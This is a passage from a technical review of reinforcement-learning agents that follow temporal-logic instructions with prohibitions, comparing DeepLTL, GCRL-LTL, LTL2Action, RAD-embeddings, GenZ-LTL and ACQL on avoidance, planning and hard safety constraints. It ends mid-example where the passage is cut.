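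Part of the fall in violation rate may come from shorter routes rather than learned avoidance. An untrained agent wanders across many squares or zones before it finds its goal. As its routes get shorter, it has fewer chances to enter a forbidden one, so its violation rate would fall even if it ignored the avoid clause. DeepLTL's low violation rate on φ8 is separate evidence that it learned to avoid. For LTL2Action, whose routes stayed long, the curves aren't enough to tell whether the fall reflects learned avoidance.

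### Which causes have ablations behind them?

Researchers can test a suspected cause directly with an *ablation*, in which they remove or change one component, retrain the agent and compare the results. The published ablations barely test the causes discussed here.

Jackermeier and Abate tested the curriculum by training DeepLTL in LetterWorld on random three-step sequences from the beginning. It learned more slowly than with the curriculum, and its results varied more between copies. They measured the discounted return, which mixes speed, success and violations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the curriculum makes the agent more or less careful. It also doesn't test the effect of starting with reach-only tasks, because only the ZoneEnv curriculum does that.

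They also found that training LTL2Action on more complex formulas made its performance worse, though they give no figures. Richer training formulas therefore may not fix the problem. An agent with a fixed training budget may learn less from hard tasks that it almost always fails.

Guo and colleagues removed GenZ-LTL's simplified observations and kept the constraint. This version was still safer than DeepLTL when the forbidden zone lay between the robot and its goal. But besides treating violations differently, the two agents were trained on different tasks and see different numbers of stages at once. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the constraint alone caused the improvement, or that DeepLTL's penalty was the problem.

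None of these papers reports varying the penalty size, the discount factor or the largest avoid set in training while holding everything else fixed. The claim that discounting makes agents trade safety for speed is based on arithmetic, while the evidence that small avoid sets in training cause violations comes from comparing agents that differ in several ways. Jackermeier and colleagues' faster code could train ten copies of DeepLTL in ZoneEnv for every combination of five penalties and three discount factors in about two hours.

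## What changes when the agent is handed an explicit avoid set?

The reward and the training formulas matter, but so does the form in which the policy receives a prohibition. LTL2Action has to extract the prohibition from an encoding of the whole formula. GCRL-LTL considers it only while following a path it has already chosen. DeepLTL receives it as a separate list and uses that list both to choose a path and to follow it.

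A separate avoid list seems to help most when the agent must avoid a colour now and visit it later, and when one route is much safer than another. It is not always needed, since LTL2Action followed long chains of avoid clauses almost perfectly without one in its developers' own tests. DeepLTL's list also guarantees less than it appears to, because it probably omits many of the prohibitions the user wrote.

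| Agent | What the planner compares | What the policy receives about the task |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | no separate planner | one vector for the whole remaining formula |
| GCRL-LTL | how hard each goal is to reach | one goal, with a separate check for forbidden zones |
| DeepLTL | the learned value of each reach-avoid sequence | a reach set and an avoid set for each remaining stage |
| RAD-embeddings | no separate planner | one vector for a whole automaton |

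### A clause inside an encoded formula

LTL2Action treats the remaining formula as a tree. For ¬yellow U blue, the top node is U, its left child is ¬ and its right child is blue, with yellow below the ¬. Each node starts with a code for its own symbol. A graph neural network then updates all the nodes in rounds:

x_v ← tanh( Σ_r (1/|N_r(v)|) Σ_{u ∈ N_r(v)} W_r x_u )

Here x_v is a list of 32 numbers at node v, and N_r(v) is the set of nodes that feed into v through a link of type r. Each link type has its own learned matrix W_r. The four types are a node's link to itself, the link into a one-part operator such as ¬, and the links from the left and right parts of a two-part operator.

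Information about yellow reaches ¬ in the first round and U in the second, through the left-hand matrix. Information about blue reaches U in the first round, through the right-hand matrix. After eight rounds, the policy receives only the vector at the top node. No part of that vector is reserved for forbidden things, so the network has to learn from rewards how information about a colour that came through ¬ and the left side of U should affect its driving.

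Vaezipoor and colleagues can train this encoder beforehand in a practice world with a single state, where each action makes one chosen proposition true. The agent must make the formula true in as few steps as possible. This teaches it which proposition to choose next, but probably little about avoidance, because it can make any proposition true without making another true on the way. It therefore has hardly any reason to distinguish a forbidden proposition from an irrelevant one. On new LetterWorld formulas with avoid clauses, the total reward (success rate minus violation rate) was 0.97 with this practice and 0.98 without it.

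### A clause that only the controller uses

In GCRL-LTL, Qiu and colleagues train a policy to reach single propositions, such as "white" or "red", and never train on formulas. The policy gets a reward for being at the goal at the end of the episode. The value function V(s, g) estimates how well this policy can reach g from state s. They also train a second function, written 𝒱(s, gᵢ, gⱼ) here, which estimates how well the policy can get from one goal to another in the current layout.

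Given a new formula, the agent builds its Büchi automaton and turns it into a graph. If several propositions lead to the same node, the node is copied so that each copy stands for one of them. Every arrow gets a cost:

cost = −log 𝒱(s, gᵢ, gⱼ)

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the values, so the path with the lowest total weight has the highest product of values. For ¬black U (white ∧ (¬yellow U red)), a value of 0.9 for reaching white and 0.8 for going on to red would give a total weight of −log 0.72. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the lowest-weight path to an accepting node and the lowest-weight loop back to it. The agent counts the loop five times when it compares paths. It then follows the chosen path one goal at a time.

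Qiu and colleagues use the same cost for an arrow whether or not it comes with a prohibition, so the cost has no term for ¬black or ¬yellow.

The prohibition takes effect only while the robot is driving, through a threshold on the value function. The agent already has a value for reaching each colour, including the forbidden ones. V(s, yellow) is high when the policy could soon bring the robot into yellow, so a value above the threshold can serve as a warning to turn away. Jackermeier and Abate set the threshold to 0.9 in ZoneEnv and 0.92 in LetterWorld. If values shrink by the usual discount factor at each step, the warning comes about 50 steps from a forbidden zone and one or two steps from a forbidden letter.

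This saves training a separate policy for avoidance, but the warning is imprecise. V(s, yellow) measures how easily the robot could enter yellow if it tried, so it can be high even when the robot is passing safely alongside the zone.

### A reach set and an avoid set for every stage

DeepLTL's method is easiest to follow with an example. The task F blue ∧ (¬blue U (green ∧ F yellow)) requires the robot to visit green and then yellow. It must also visit blue, but not before green. If zones don't overlap, the automaton has these arrows, plus the nodes *done* and *failed*:

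| Node | What remains | Arrows to other nodes |
|---|---|---|
| *start* | the whole formula | green → *two left*; blue → *failed* |
| *two left* | F blue ∧ F yellow | blue → *yellow left*; yellow → *blue left* |
| *yellow left* | F yellow | yellow → *done* |
| *blue left* | F blue | blue → *done* |

A depth-first search lists every path from the current node to an accepting cycle, which here is just *done* looping back to itself. Let δ(q, a) be the node that follows q when assignment a occurs. For step i of a path, Jackermeier and Abate define

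A⁺ᵢ = {a : δ(qᵢ, a) = qᵢ₊₁}

A⁻ᵢ = {a : a ∉ A⁺ᵢ and δ(qᵢ, a) ≠ qᵢ}

A⁺ᵢ contains the assignments that lead to the next node on the path, and A⁻ᵢ is the wider avoid set described earlier, before any pruning. The example has two paths, which give two reach-avoid sequences:

| Stage | Blue before yellow | Yellow before blue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reach {green}, avoid {blue} | reach {green}, avoid {blue} |
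| 2 | reach {blue}, avoid {yellow} | reach {yellow}, avoid {blue} |
| 3 | reach {yellow}, avoid nothing | reach {blue}, avoid nothing |

A neural network then encodes each set A as

e_A = ρ( Σ_{a ∈ A} φ(a) )

In ZoneEnv, φ maps each assignment to a learned vector of 16 numbers. The network adds up the vectors in a set, so the order of the set's members has no effect, and ρ turns the sum into a 16-number code. The network concatenates the codes for the reach set and the avoid set to represent one stage. A recurrent network reads the stages from last to first so that the current stage has the most influence on the final summary.

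The policy and the value function both receive this summary. The agent computes the value V(s, σ) of each sequence σ and follows the one with the highest value. For example, if blue is on the way from green to yellow, visiting blue before yellow should have a higher value. When the robot enters green, the automaton moves to *two left* and the agent compares the remaining sequences again.

In this representation, blue moves from the avoid half of the input to the reach half when its role changes. LTL2Action's vector has to encode both roles at once, because the formula contains F blue and ¬blue.

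### Avoiding a colour now and visiting it later

The example formula is one of Jackermeier and Abate's ZoneEnv tests, and LTL2Action succeeded on it in only 14% of episodes. The table compares the agents' success rates on this formula and three others. The last column shows a version of DeepLTL that uses a small Transformer (a more complex type of sequence network) instead of the recurrent network.

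| Formula | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | DeepLTL with Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F blue ∧ (¬blue U (green ∧ F yellow)) | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ F green) | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| ¬green U ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ (¬green U yellow)) | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| F (blue ∨ green) ∧ F yellow ∧ F magenta | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

A gap in LTL2Action's training might explain its low score. Length doesn't explain it, because the first formula is no longer than the others. Vaezipoor and colleagues never let a proposition appear twice in a training formula with avoid clauses, to rule out impossible tasks such as ¬a U a. If the later experiments kept this rule, LTL2Action never practised avoiding something that it would have to reach later. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, it did worst on φ8 and φ15, which also forbid things that the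 agent must reach later.

LTL2Action succeeded in 93% of episodes on ((green ∨ blue) ⇒ (¬yellow U magenta)) U yellow, where yellow is both the goal and a color to avoid. This result may not be an exception to the pattern, because the robot can satisfy the formula by going straight to yellow. The prohibition on yellow applies only if the robot enters green or blue first.

The Transformer results show that an explicit avoid set isn't enough by itself. Both versions of DeepLTL receive the same sets, but switching the sequence network to a Transformer cut success on the first formula from 91% to 46%. On the last formula, which forbids nothing, success fell by only three percentage points. The Transformer version also drove more slowly, so some of its extra failures may be timeouts.

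### A layout that penalises careless planning

In random layouts, GCRL-LTL's failure to plan around prohibitions costs it fairly little. The third formula in the table offers a choice of goals and forbids green, and GCRL-LTL was only six points behind DeepLTL on it. The choice matters much more in the layout described earlier, which Jackermeier and Abate built to expose this weakness. The task was

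(¬blue U (green ∨ yellow)) ∧ F magenta

The blue zones made green dangerous to reach, so yellow was the safer choice. DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6% of episodes, LTL2Action in 50.2% and GCRL-LTL in 9.2%, over five trained copies with 100 episodes each.

GCRL-LTL chose green because its planner uses values from a policy that never had to avoid anything. Suppose this policy, which is free to drive through blue, has a value of 0.9 for reaching green and 0.8 for reaching yellow, and magenta is equally easy to reach from both. The planner compares the negative logs of these values, about 0.11 for green and 0.22 for yellow, and picks green because its number is lower. If staying out of blue lowers the real value of heading for green to 0.1, green's number should be 2.3 and the planner should pick yellow, but it never makes this second calculation.

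The controller then has to carry out a bad plan. Qiu and colleagues plan only once, from the initial state, though they mention replanning at intervals as a possible improvement. So a robot that finds blue in its way can't switch to yellow. It can go through blue or wait until time runs out, and the published success rates don't show which happened more often.

Jackermeier and Abate say that DeepLTL chooses yellow because it accounts for the prohibition when it selects a sequence. Their definitions suggest a slightly different explanation. Green and yellow belong to the same reach set because both lead to the same automaton node, where only F magenta remains. Comparing sequences therefore only settles whether to visit magenta first. Unless the code splits the reach set, the policy itself must choose between green and yellow, using an input that lists both as goals and blue as forbidden.

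An agent would score about the same as LTL2Action's 50.2% if it chose between green and yellow at random, did well when it went to yellow and usually failed when it went to green. The same score would also result if about half of the trained copies always preferred yellow. The test shows that planning without the avoid clause can fail badly, but it used a single layout built to expose the problem, so it can't show how often the problem arises.

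### Six avoid clauses in a row

In LetterWorld, Jackermeier and Abate compared two kinds of long formula, each with twelve propositions. One requires the agent to reach twelve letters in order and has no avoid clauses. The other is the six-stage chain of avoid clauses described earlier, with six letters to reach and six to avoid.

| Agent | Twelve goals: success | Steps per goal | Six goals with avoid clauses: success | Steps per goal |
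|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.89 | 4.0 | 0.13 | 9.4 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.93 | 5.0 | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| DeepLTL | 0.98 | 3.6 | 0.95 | 4.2 |

The steps per goal are the average length of successful runs divided by the number of letters to reach.

LTL2Action reached twelve letters in order in 89% of episodes, so it can evidently handle a long formula. With avoid clauses, it succeeded in only 13% of episodes, and those successes took more than twice as many steps per goal. Detours around a single forbidden letter can't account for that many extra steps. The agent seems to have had trouble working out which letter to visit next, so many of its failures may be timeouts.

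GCRL-LTL's result may have a simpler explanation. An agent that follows a fixed plan doesn't go back to repeat a stage after breaking a nested clause. GCRL-LTL's 62% is close to the 64% estimated earlier for an agent that ignores all six clauses and never retries.

Vaezipoor and colleagues had run almost the same six-stage test in 2021, with a very different result. LTL2Action's total reward, averaged over 30 trained copies, was 0.99 with pretraining and 0.98 without, so it must have succeeded in at least 98% of episodes. Its discounted return of 0.35 corresponds to about 17 steps per episode, compared with about 25 for DeepLTL's successful runs. On these figures, the original LTL2Action was both faster and more reliable than DeepLTL.

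The most obvious difference is in the training formulas. The original agent trained entirely on formulas with avoid clauses, which had up to three stages and up to two chains in parallel. In the later comparison, it trained on a mixture of reach-only formulas and two-stage chains. The amount of training may also have differed. Either way, the 13% is weak evidence that an encoded formula conveys prohibitions poorly.

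The 2021 experiments included an agent with something close to an explicit avoid set. For each proposition, this "myopic" baseline observed whether making it true would advance the formula, have no effect or make it unsatisfiable. On six-stage chains its total reward was 0.71, well below LTL2Action's, and its discounted return implies roughly 37 steps per episode. Looking only one stage ahead can't explain this slow progress, because going to the nearest copy of each letter in turn would take about 17 steps. The baseline probably never learned to use its information well. GenZ-LTL also sees only one stage at a time and is the most reliable of the five agents, so the baseline's result doesn't show that single-stage avoid sets are a poor design.

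### Can DeepLTL drop a real prohibition?

As noted earlier, DeepLTL prunes A⁻, which also contains assignments that merely depart from the plan. In the example task, entering blue at the start ruins everything. Entering yellow at the second stage of the "blue before yellow" sequence only completes the errands in another order. Jackermeier and Abate keep only what they call strict negative assignments. An assignment that leads to node q′ stays in the avoid set if

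V(s, σ) − max V(s, σ′) ≥ λ

where σ is the rest of the current sequence and σ′ ranges over all the sequences available from q′. They set λ to 0.4 in every experiment. For the early visit to yellow, the task that remains is at least as easy as before, so the difference is close to zero or negative and yellow correctly leaves the set.

The paper doesn't specify the value of the maximum for an assignment that leads to *failed*, the case where the prohibition matters most. No path from *failed* leads to an accepting cycle, so there are no sequences σ′ to maximize over. If the code uses minus infinity, the fatal assignment always stays in the set. If it uses −1, the reward for failing, the assignment drops out only when V(s, σ) is below −0.6, which would mean the agent already expects to fail.

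If the code uses zero, though, the agent would lose its prohibitions on every long task, because discounting alone pushes the value below 0.4 when success is more than about 15 steps away in LetterWorld or 460 in ZoneEnv.

DeepLTL's violation rates suggest that the code doesn't use zero as the default. The ZoneEnv formulas φ10 and φ15 open with the same fatal prohibition, on magenta and yellow. The success rates and step counts reported by Guo and colleagues imply that DeepLTL's value at the start is about 0.49 on φ10 and 0.17 on φ15. If the default were zero, the prohibition would stay in the avoid set on φ10 but drop out on φ15, and violations should be far more common on φ15. The measured rates were 9% on φ10 and 12% on φ15. Fatal assignments therefore probably stay in the avoid set, although inaccurate learned values could also explain why the rates are so close.

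Nested clauses are a different matter, because the agent can recover from a breach. Under ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d)), touching *c* after *b* costs the agent only a second visit to *b*. In LetterWorld each letter is about 2.75 steps away, so the values are roughly:

before touching *c*: 0.94^2.75 ≈ 0.84

after touching *c*: 0.94^5.5 ≈ 0.71

The difference of 0.13 is far below 0.4, so *c* drops out of the avoid set. The user wrote "not *c* until *d*", but the policy's input no longer includes *c*. To stay in the set, an assignment must set the agent back by more than eight steps in LetterWorld or 255 in ZoneEnv, even if the task is otherwise almost complete, and losing one stage usually sets it back less than that.

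This changes what the six-stage test measures. Violating the avoid clause in any of the last five stages normally sets the agent back only one stage, so the threshold probably removes most of those five clauses. DeepLTL's 95% success rate is consistent with an agent that obeys the first avoid clause, mostly ignores the others and repeats a stage when it has to.

DeepLTL interprets the formula correctly here, but someone who writes a nested clause as a safety rule may not realise that it allows a second attempt. To rule out a second attempt after touching *c*, they could write (¬a U b) ∧ G (b ⇒ (¬c U d)), which requires every visit to *b* to be followed by *d* with no *c* in between.

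The threshold also makes the avoid set depend on how accurate the learned value function is. Checking the automaton would be safer for fatal assignments, since an assignment is fatal exactly when no accepting cycle is reachable from the node it leads to. The agent could always keep fatal assignments in the avoid set and apply the threshold only to the rest. Jackermeier and Abate describe how λ affects the agent's flexibility but report no results for values other than 0.4.

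### Avoidance as arrows in an automaton

RAD-embeddings encode the whole automaton instead of listing its avoid sets. In *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2024) build on the observation that any path through a deterministic finite automaton is a sequence of reach-avoid tasks. In the automaton for ¬yellow U blue, the prohibition is the arrow from *waiting* to *failed*. A graph neural network compresses the nodes and arrows into a vector for the policy.

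Most automata have many paths to success, often infinitely many, and the reach-avoid tasks along them interact. In a nested clause, for example, a wrong step can send the agent back to an earlier stage. To cover such cases in training, *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* generates "reach-avoid derived" automata, which give the method its name. A program starts with a simple chain of reach-avoid stages, mutates it one or more times, and minimises the result by merging equivalent nodes. The encoder first trains on these automata in a one-state practice world, much like LTL2Action's, so that it can learn to represent tasks before the agent learns to move.

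Jackermeier and Abate compared this agent with DeepLTL in ZoneEnv. On six formulas whose automata have four to eight nodes, the two agents' success rates were within four percentage points, but RAD-embeddings took about 40% to 80% more steps. On two tasks with automata of 15 and 19 nodes, RAD-embeddings succeeded in 65% and 66% of episodes and DeepLTL in 92% and 94%. The success rates for RAD-embeddings on these larger tasks had standard deviations of more than 30 points across copies, so some copies may have done well.

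Explicit sequences seem to help as the automaton grows, but they don't necessarily reduce violations. RAD-embeddings received no separate avoid set, yet it broke φ15 far less often than DeepLTL.

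## Does treating avoidance as a hard constraint solve the problem?

A hard constraint seems to make violations much rarer, but it doesn't eliminate them. GenZ-LTL, which Guo and colleagues trained with such a constraint, violated the finite formulas in at most 2% of episodes in their main comparison and in up to 9% when it controlled a four-legged robot. In ZoneEnv episodes of 10,000 steps, it entered forbidden zones 3% to 7% of the time. It is also unclear how much of the reduction comes from the constraint, because GenZ-LTL receives simplified sensor readings that already mark what is forbidden.

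### One subgoal and two signals

GenZ-LTL's policy handles one reach-avoid subgoal at a time, written σ = (α⁺, A⁻), where α⁺ is one assignment to reach and A⁻ is the avoid set. A search over the automaton finds the candidate subgoals, and the agent picks a new one whenever the automaton moves to another node.

At each training step, the agent receives two numbers:

r = 1 if the current assignment is α⁺, and 0 otherwise

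h = 1 if the current assignment is in A⁻, and −1 otherwise

DeepLTL's reward combines success and violation in one total, so a quick success can outweigh some risk of the −1 penalty for a violation. GenZ-LTL learns separate value functions for success and violation. When the agent reaches its subgoal, training continues from the same position with a new random subgoal that the position neither satisfies nor violates. A violation ends the episode.

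### The worst moment instead of the total

The *reachability value* V_h(s) is the highest value of h that occurs from state s onwards:

V_h(s) = max h(s_t) over all steps t ≥ 0, starting from s₀ = s

V_h(s) equals 1 if the agent ever enters the avoid set from state s onward and −1 if it never does, so requiring V_h(s) ≤ 0 rules out any future violation. The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that identifies the states from which a controller can keep a system out of danger.

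A more common method in safe reinforcement learning assigns a cost of 1 to every step in a forbidden place and keeps the discounted sum of costs below a limit. The table compares the two measures on five-step trajectories, with γ = 0.9 to make the discounting visible.

| Trajectory | Highest h | Discounted sum of costs |
|---|---|---|
| ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, {blue} | −1 | 0 |
| ∅, ∅, {yellow}, ∅, {blue} | 1 | 0.81 |
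| ∅, ∅, ∅, {yellow}, {blue} | 1 | 0.73 |
| ∅, {yellow}, {yellow}, {yellow}, {blue} | 1 | 2.44 |

Every trajectory that touches yellow breaks ¬yellow U blue, and the maximum is the same for all of them. The sum depends on how long the agent stays in yellow and how late it enters, neither of which affects whether the formula is satisfied. With a limit of 1 on the sum, the agent could briefly cross yellow without breaking the constraint. A limit of 0 would rule that out, but the agent would have to estimate the long-run total accurately enough to tell whether it is exactly zero.

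The difference is smaller in GenZ-LTL's training than in the table because episodes end at the first forbidden step, so costs would not accumulate.

### The objective and its multiplier

Guo and colleagues start from the feasible set S_f, which their formula defines as the states from which some policy can keep V_h at or below zero. Inside this set, the agent should earn as much reward as it can without any violation. Outside it, violations are unavoidable and the agent should only try to lower V_h. In symbols, with V_r for the expected discounted reward:

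maximise E[ V_r(s) · 1(s ∈ S_f) − V_h(s) · 1(s ∉ S_f) ]

subject to V_h(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s in S_f

The expression 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E averages over starting states and random subgoals.

The agent doesn't know S_f in advance, so it can't solve this problem directly. It uses a *Lagrange multiplier* λ instead, which is a weight on the constraint that training adjusts along with the policy. Leaving out the parts that keep each policy update small, the training problem is

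min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of E[ V_r(s) − λ(s) V_h(s) ]

Training changes the policy to raise this expression and changes λ to lower it. λ grows where V_h is positive, which penalizes violations more heavily, and shrinks towards zero where V_h is negative, which lets reward dominate the policy's training. A neural network computes λ from the state and the subgoal, so the weight can be large beside a forbidden zone and small in open ground. In a state from which no policy can avoid a violation, λ keeps growing until the policy is trained almost entirely to lower V_h.

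The earlier discounting example, with its two routes to blue, shows the effect. Reaching blue is worth 0.741 by the direct route, which enters yellow with probability p, and 0.548 by the safe detour. On average, V_h is 2p − 1 for the direct route and −1 for the detour. The table gives V_r − λV_h when p is 10%, and the highest p at which the direct route still scores higher.

| λ | Direct route, p = 10% | Detour | Better route | Highest risk accepted |
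|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.55 | direct | 26% |
| 1 | 1.47 | 1.55 | detour | 7% |
| 10 | 8.67 | 10.55 | detour | 0.9% |

For any fixed λ, this is equivalent to a penalty of 2λ for a violation. But training sets the multiplier separately for each state, so the designer doesn't have to guess a single number that is large enough to deter violations but small enough that the robot still moves.

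At test time, the agent pursues the candidate subgoal with the highest value of the same expression, V_r − λV_h. It can therefore choose a slower goal over one that is quick to reach but hard to reach safely. GCRL-LTL's planner could not take that difficulty into account.

### How hard is the hard constraint?

The constraint is probably weaker than its name suggests. Guo and colleagues describe V_h as the worst case, but their agent learns it by minimising squared error, which produces an average over outcomes. For a route with risk p, that average is 2p − 1, so the constraint is met whenever p is 50% or less. A direct route with a 10% risk has an average of −0.8 and satisfies the constraint comfortably. Training would then push λ towards zero, at which point the agent would accept a risk of up to 26%.

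If neither the policy nor the simulator is random, p is always 0 or 1, so the worst case and the average are the same. During training, however, the policy samples its actions.

GenZ-LTL's measured violation rates are far below 26%, so something else must keep them down. The constraint may have most of its effect close to the forbidden zone. A robot that is about to slide into yellow has a p near 1, so λ becomes large there and the robot learns to turn away while it still can. Guo and colleagues also use deterministic execution in their tests, which removes the random slips. A stricter threshold would be easy to try, and requiring V_h ≤ −0.98 would cap the average risk at 1%. They report no such experiment.

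### One sensor reading for everything forbidden

The ZoneEnv robot normally has a separate lidar reading for each colour. GenZ-LTL replaces these with two readings, one for the goal and one for everything in the avoid set. To build the "avoid" reading, a program takes the distance to the nearest forbidden zone along each beam. Suppose that yellow and magenta are both forbidden and the lidar has three beams:

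| Reading | Beam 1 | Beam 2 | Beam 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to yellow | 5.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Distance to magenta | 1.2 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Merged "avoid" reading | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Colours that are neither goals nor forbidden disappear from the input. In LetterWorld, the program marks each square as reach, avoid or neutral. Guo and colleagues call this *subgoal-induced observation reduction*.

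GenZ-LTL's policy never receives the formula, the ¬ sign or the name of a colour. The automaton handles the negation beforehand, so the network only has to learn to approach one reading and stay away from the other. An agent that had seen yellow only as a goal could avoid it immediately, because a yellow zone in the "avoid" reading looks exactly like a green one. This is why GenZ-LTL can handle colours absent from its training, but it also means that its success is not evidence that a network can learn what "not" means.

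The reduction also keeps the input small. Without it, Guo and colleagues encode a subgoal as a string of |AP| + 2^|AP| bits, where |AP| is the number of propositions. That comes to 20 bits for four colours and 1,034 for ten.

In return, the method makes several assumptions about the sensors and labels:

- The observation splits into a part that doesn't depend on the propositions, such as the robot's speed, and a part that does.
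- The second part contains a separate reading for each assignment, and all these readings come from the same kind of sensor, up to a known transformation. For example, the green lidar could be mounted back to front relative to the blue one.
- The readings vary monotonically, so that an operation such as taking the minimum preserves their meaning.
- A known labelling function reports which propositions are true in each state.

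An instruction like "stay below walking pace until you reach blue" violates the second assumption, because speed is not a distance and can't be merged with the lidar readings. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that new propositions of this kind, including ones about speed or heading, remain an open problem.

Overlapping zones are another difficulty. If only the overlap of blue and green is forbidden, using the distance to the nearer colour would forbid both colours entirely, so the robot would need a separate reading for the overlap. Guo and colleagues tested GenZ-LTL in a version of ZoneEnv with overlapping zones, where it succeeded more often than DeepLTL and violated less. But every formula in that test had an overlap as the goal and whole colours to avoid, such as ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ green).

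For self-driving cars, they suggest that image segmentation software could mark other cars and pedestrians as "avoid". The policy would then depend completely on that software. If the software missed a pedestrian, a policy that obeyed its constraint perfectly could still drive into the person.

### Which part does the work?

Guo and colleagues ran their ablation in a ZoneEnv layout with one zone of each colour and the forbidden zone directly between the robot and its goal. Under ¬magenta U blue, for example, the robot has to go around magenta to reach blue. They compared the full GenZ-LTL, DeepLTL, and a version of GenZ-LTL that keeps the constraint but receives the separate colour readings and the bit string.

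GenZ-LTL was safer than DeepLTL even without the merged readings, and adding them improved its performance further. The written account doesn't give the size of either difference, so we can't use it to calculate how much of the improvement came from the constraint and how much from the merged readings.

The table shows which combinations the experiment covers.

| | Separate readings | Merged readings |
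|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 and −1 | DeepLTL (approximately) | missing |
| Constraint | GenZ-LTL without observation reduction | full GenZ-LTL |

The two versions in the bottom row differ only in how the agent receives the world and the subgoal, so the improvement between them comes from merging the readings. The constraint's share of the gain is less certain because DeepLTL also differs from GenZ-LTL in its training tasks and in how many stages the agent sees at once.

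The missing agent would have merged readings and an ordinary penalty, and it might do quite well. With separate readings, a −1 for entering yellow teaches the network little about green. Merging the readings makes every −1 concern the same input, so the few penalties in each batch of training data would all teach the network the same thing. If this agent also broke its formulas in only 1% or 2% of episodes, the constraint would be mostly unnecessary, at least on short tasks.

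The experiment would take little work because Guo and colleagues built GenZ-LTL by modifying DeepLTL's code, with the same policy network size, and a training run takes them about three hours. Repeating the comparison on tasks that never end would also be worthwhile, because the gap between the two agents is largest there and the published ablation covers only single-stage tasks.

### Constraints that change during a task

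*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025), which appeared at NeurIPS 2025 as GenZ-LTL did, provides a cleaner test of one ingredient. Its method, ACQL, trains a single goal-conditioned policy for a task whose prohibitions change from stage to stage. The policy covers all the goals and constraints in one formula, but a new formula requires new training, so ACQL is not zero-shot.

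ACQL takes its prohibitions directly from the automaton. At each state, a program finds the transitions to states from which success is impossible and negates their conditions. For ¬yellow U blue, this gives "not yellow" before blue and no prohibition afterwards. An inaccurate value function therefore can't cause a fatal assignment to be left out of the prohibitions, as it might with DeepLTL's threshold.

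The safety signal c is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. It also measures how far the robot is from the boundary, so a near miss scores lower than a wide detour, whereas GenZ-LTL's h is −1 in both cases. The agent learns Q_r(s, a), the expected reward after taking action a, and Q_c(s, a), the expected lowest value of c from then on. Among the actions with Q_c above zero, it takes the one with the highest Q_r. There is no multiplier, and an action that fails the Q_c test is excluded however high its reward. But Q_c is also an average, so an action with a small chance of making the robot unsafe can still pass.

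Manganaris and colleagues tested three kinds of simulated robot, with five trained copies of each and 16 episodes of 1,000 steps per copy. The table gives ACQL's percentage success rates on the tasks with an obstacle.

| Task | Point robot | Quadcopter | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal and never enter the obstacle | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 95.0 ± 11.2 | 85.0 ± 3.4 |
| Avoid the obstacle until one goal, then reach another | 60.0 ± 54.8 | 97.5 ± 3.4 | 87.5 ± 10.8 |
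| Visit two goals in a loop and never enter the obstacle | 62.5 ± 41.8 | 82.5 ± 35.0 | 77.5 ± 12.9 |

The results don't include separate violation rates. The success rates only set an upper limit on violations, so the four-legged robot entered the obstacle in at most 22.5% of looping episodes. Three perfect copies and two complete failures would produce the figure of 60.0 ± 54.8, which suggests that training sometimes fails altogether.

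The most useful result is an ablation in which Manganaris and colleagues replaced the worst-moment constraint with a discounted sum of costs, using the best of four limits they tried for the sum. On tasks with safety constraints, success fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. The main results would give 87.5% for the same tasks instead of 75.4%, so the ablation may come from separate runs, but the drop is far too large for this to matter. The sum seems to have been much harder to learn. Because the measure is again success, the experiment doesn't show whether the robots with the sum entered the obstacle or just failed to reach their goals.

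ACQL also did far better than the logical options framework, a baseline that subtracts 1,000 points for each step that breaks a prohibition. The framework succeeded in 76% to 100% of episodes on tasks with two goals and no obstacle, but in 0% to 15% when the task was to reach one goal and never enter an obstacle. Manganaris and colleagues conclude that the penalty doesn't reliably keep robots out of the obstacle. Some of the robots may instead have stopped trying to reach the goal, as the earlier calculation for a penalty of 21 would predict.

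### No guarantee in training or in use

An agent that learns a constraint from experience has to break it first. GenZ-LTL learns which states have a high V_h by driving into forbidden zones during its 15 million training steps, which is harmless in simulation but not on a real robot. Manganaris and colleagues avoided this problem by training a robot arm's policy in a simulated cabinet with exactly the same geometry as the real one. After the policy succeeded in all 16 simulated trials, they ran it on the real arm.

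After training, V_h is still a neural network's estimate, and all the violations in GenZ-LTL's test results come from trained agents. Manganaris and colleagues prove that ACQL converges to the best policy that respects the constraint when the numbers of states and actions are finite. The proof doesn't cover a robot with continuous position and speed.

Their proof also requires the discount factor for safety to approach 1 during training. Suppose the safety signal is always 1 or −1 and the robot is certain to break its constraint in k steps. With a fixed discount factor γ, Q_c is 1 − 2γᵏ, which becomes positive once k is large enough. At γ = 0.998, a certain violation more than 346 steps away would count as safe. Guo and colleagues don't describe such a schedule for GenZ-LTL, though their policy update also discounts the safety signal. The effect is probably small there, because reaching one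 ZoneEnv subgoal usually takes well under 346 steps.

Both methods also rely on a labelling function that makes no mistakes. The constraint applies to the labels, so it does not stop the agent from entering a yellow zone that the detector misses. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) addresses *grounding*, the problem of connecting propositions to raw observations, for agents of this kind.

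### Safe now, trapped later

GenZ-LTL chooses the best subgoal for the current stage and ignores the ones after it. This can lead it into a place with no safe way to continue. Consider a robot with the task

F blue ∧ G (blue ⇒ (¬green U magenta))

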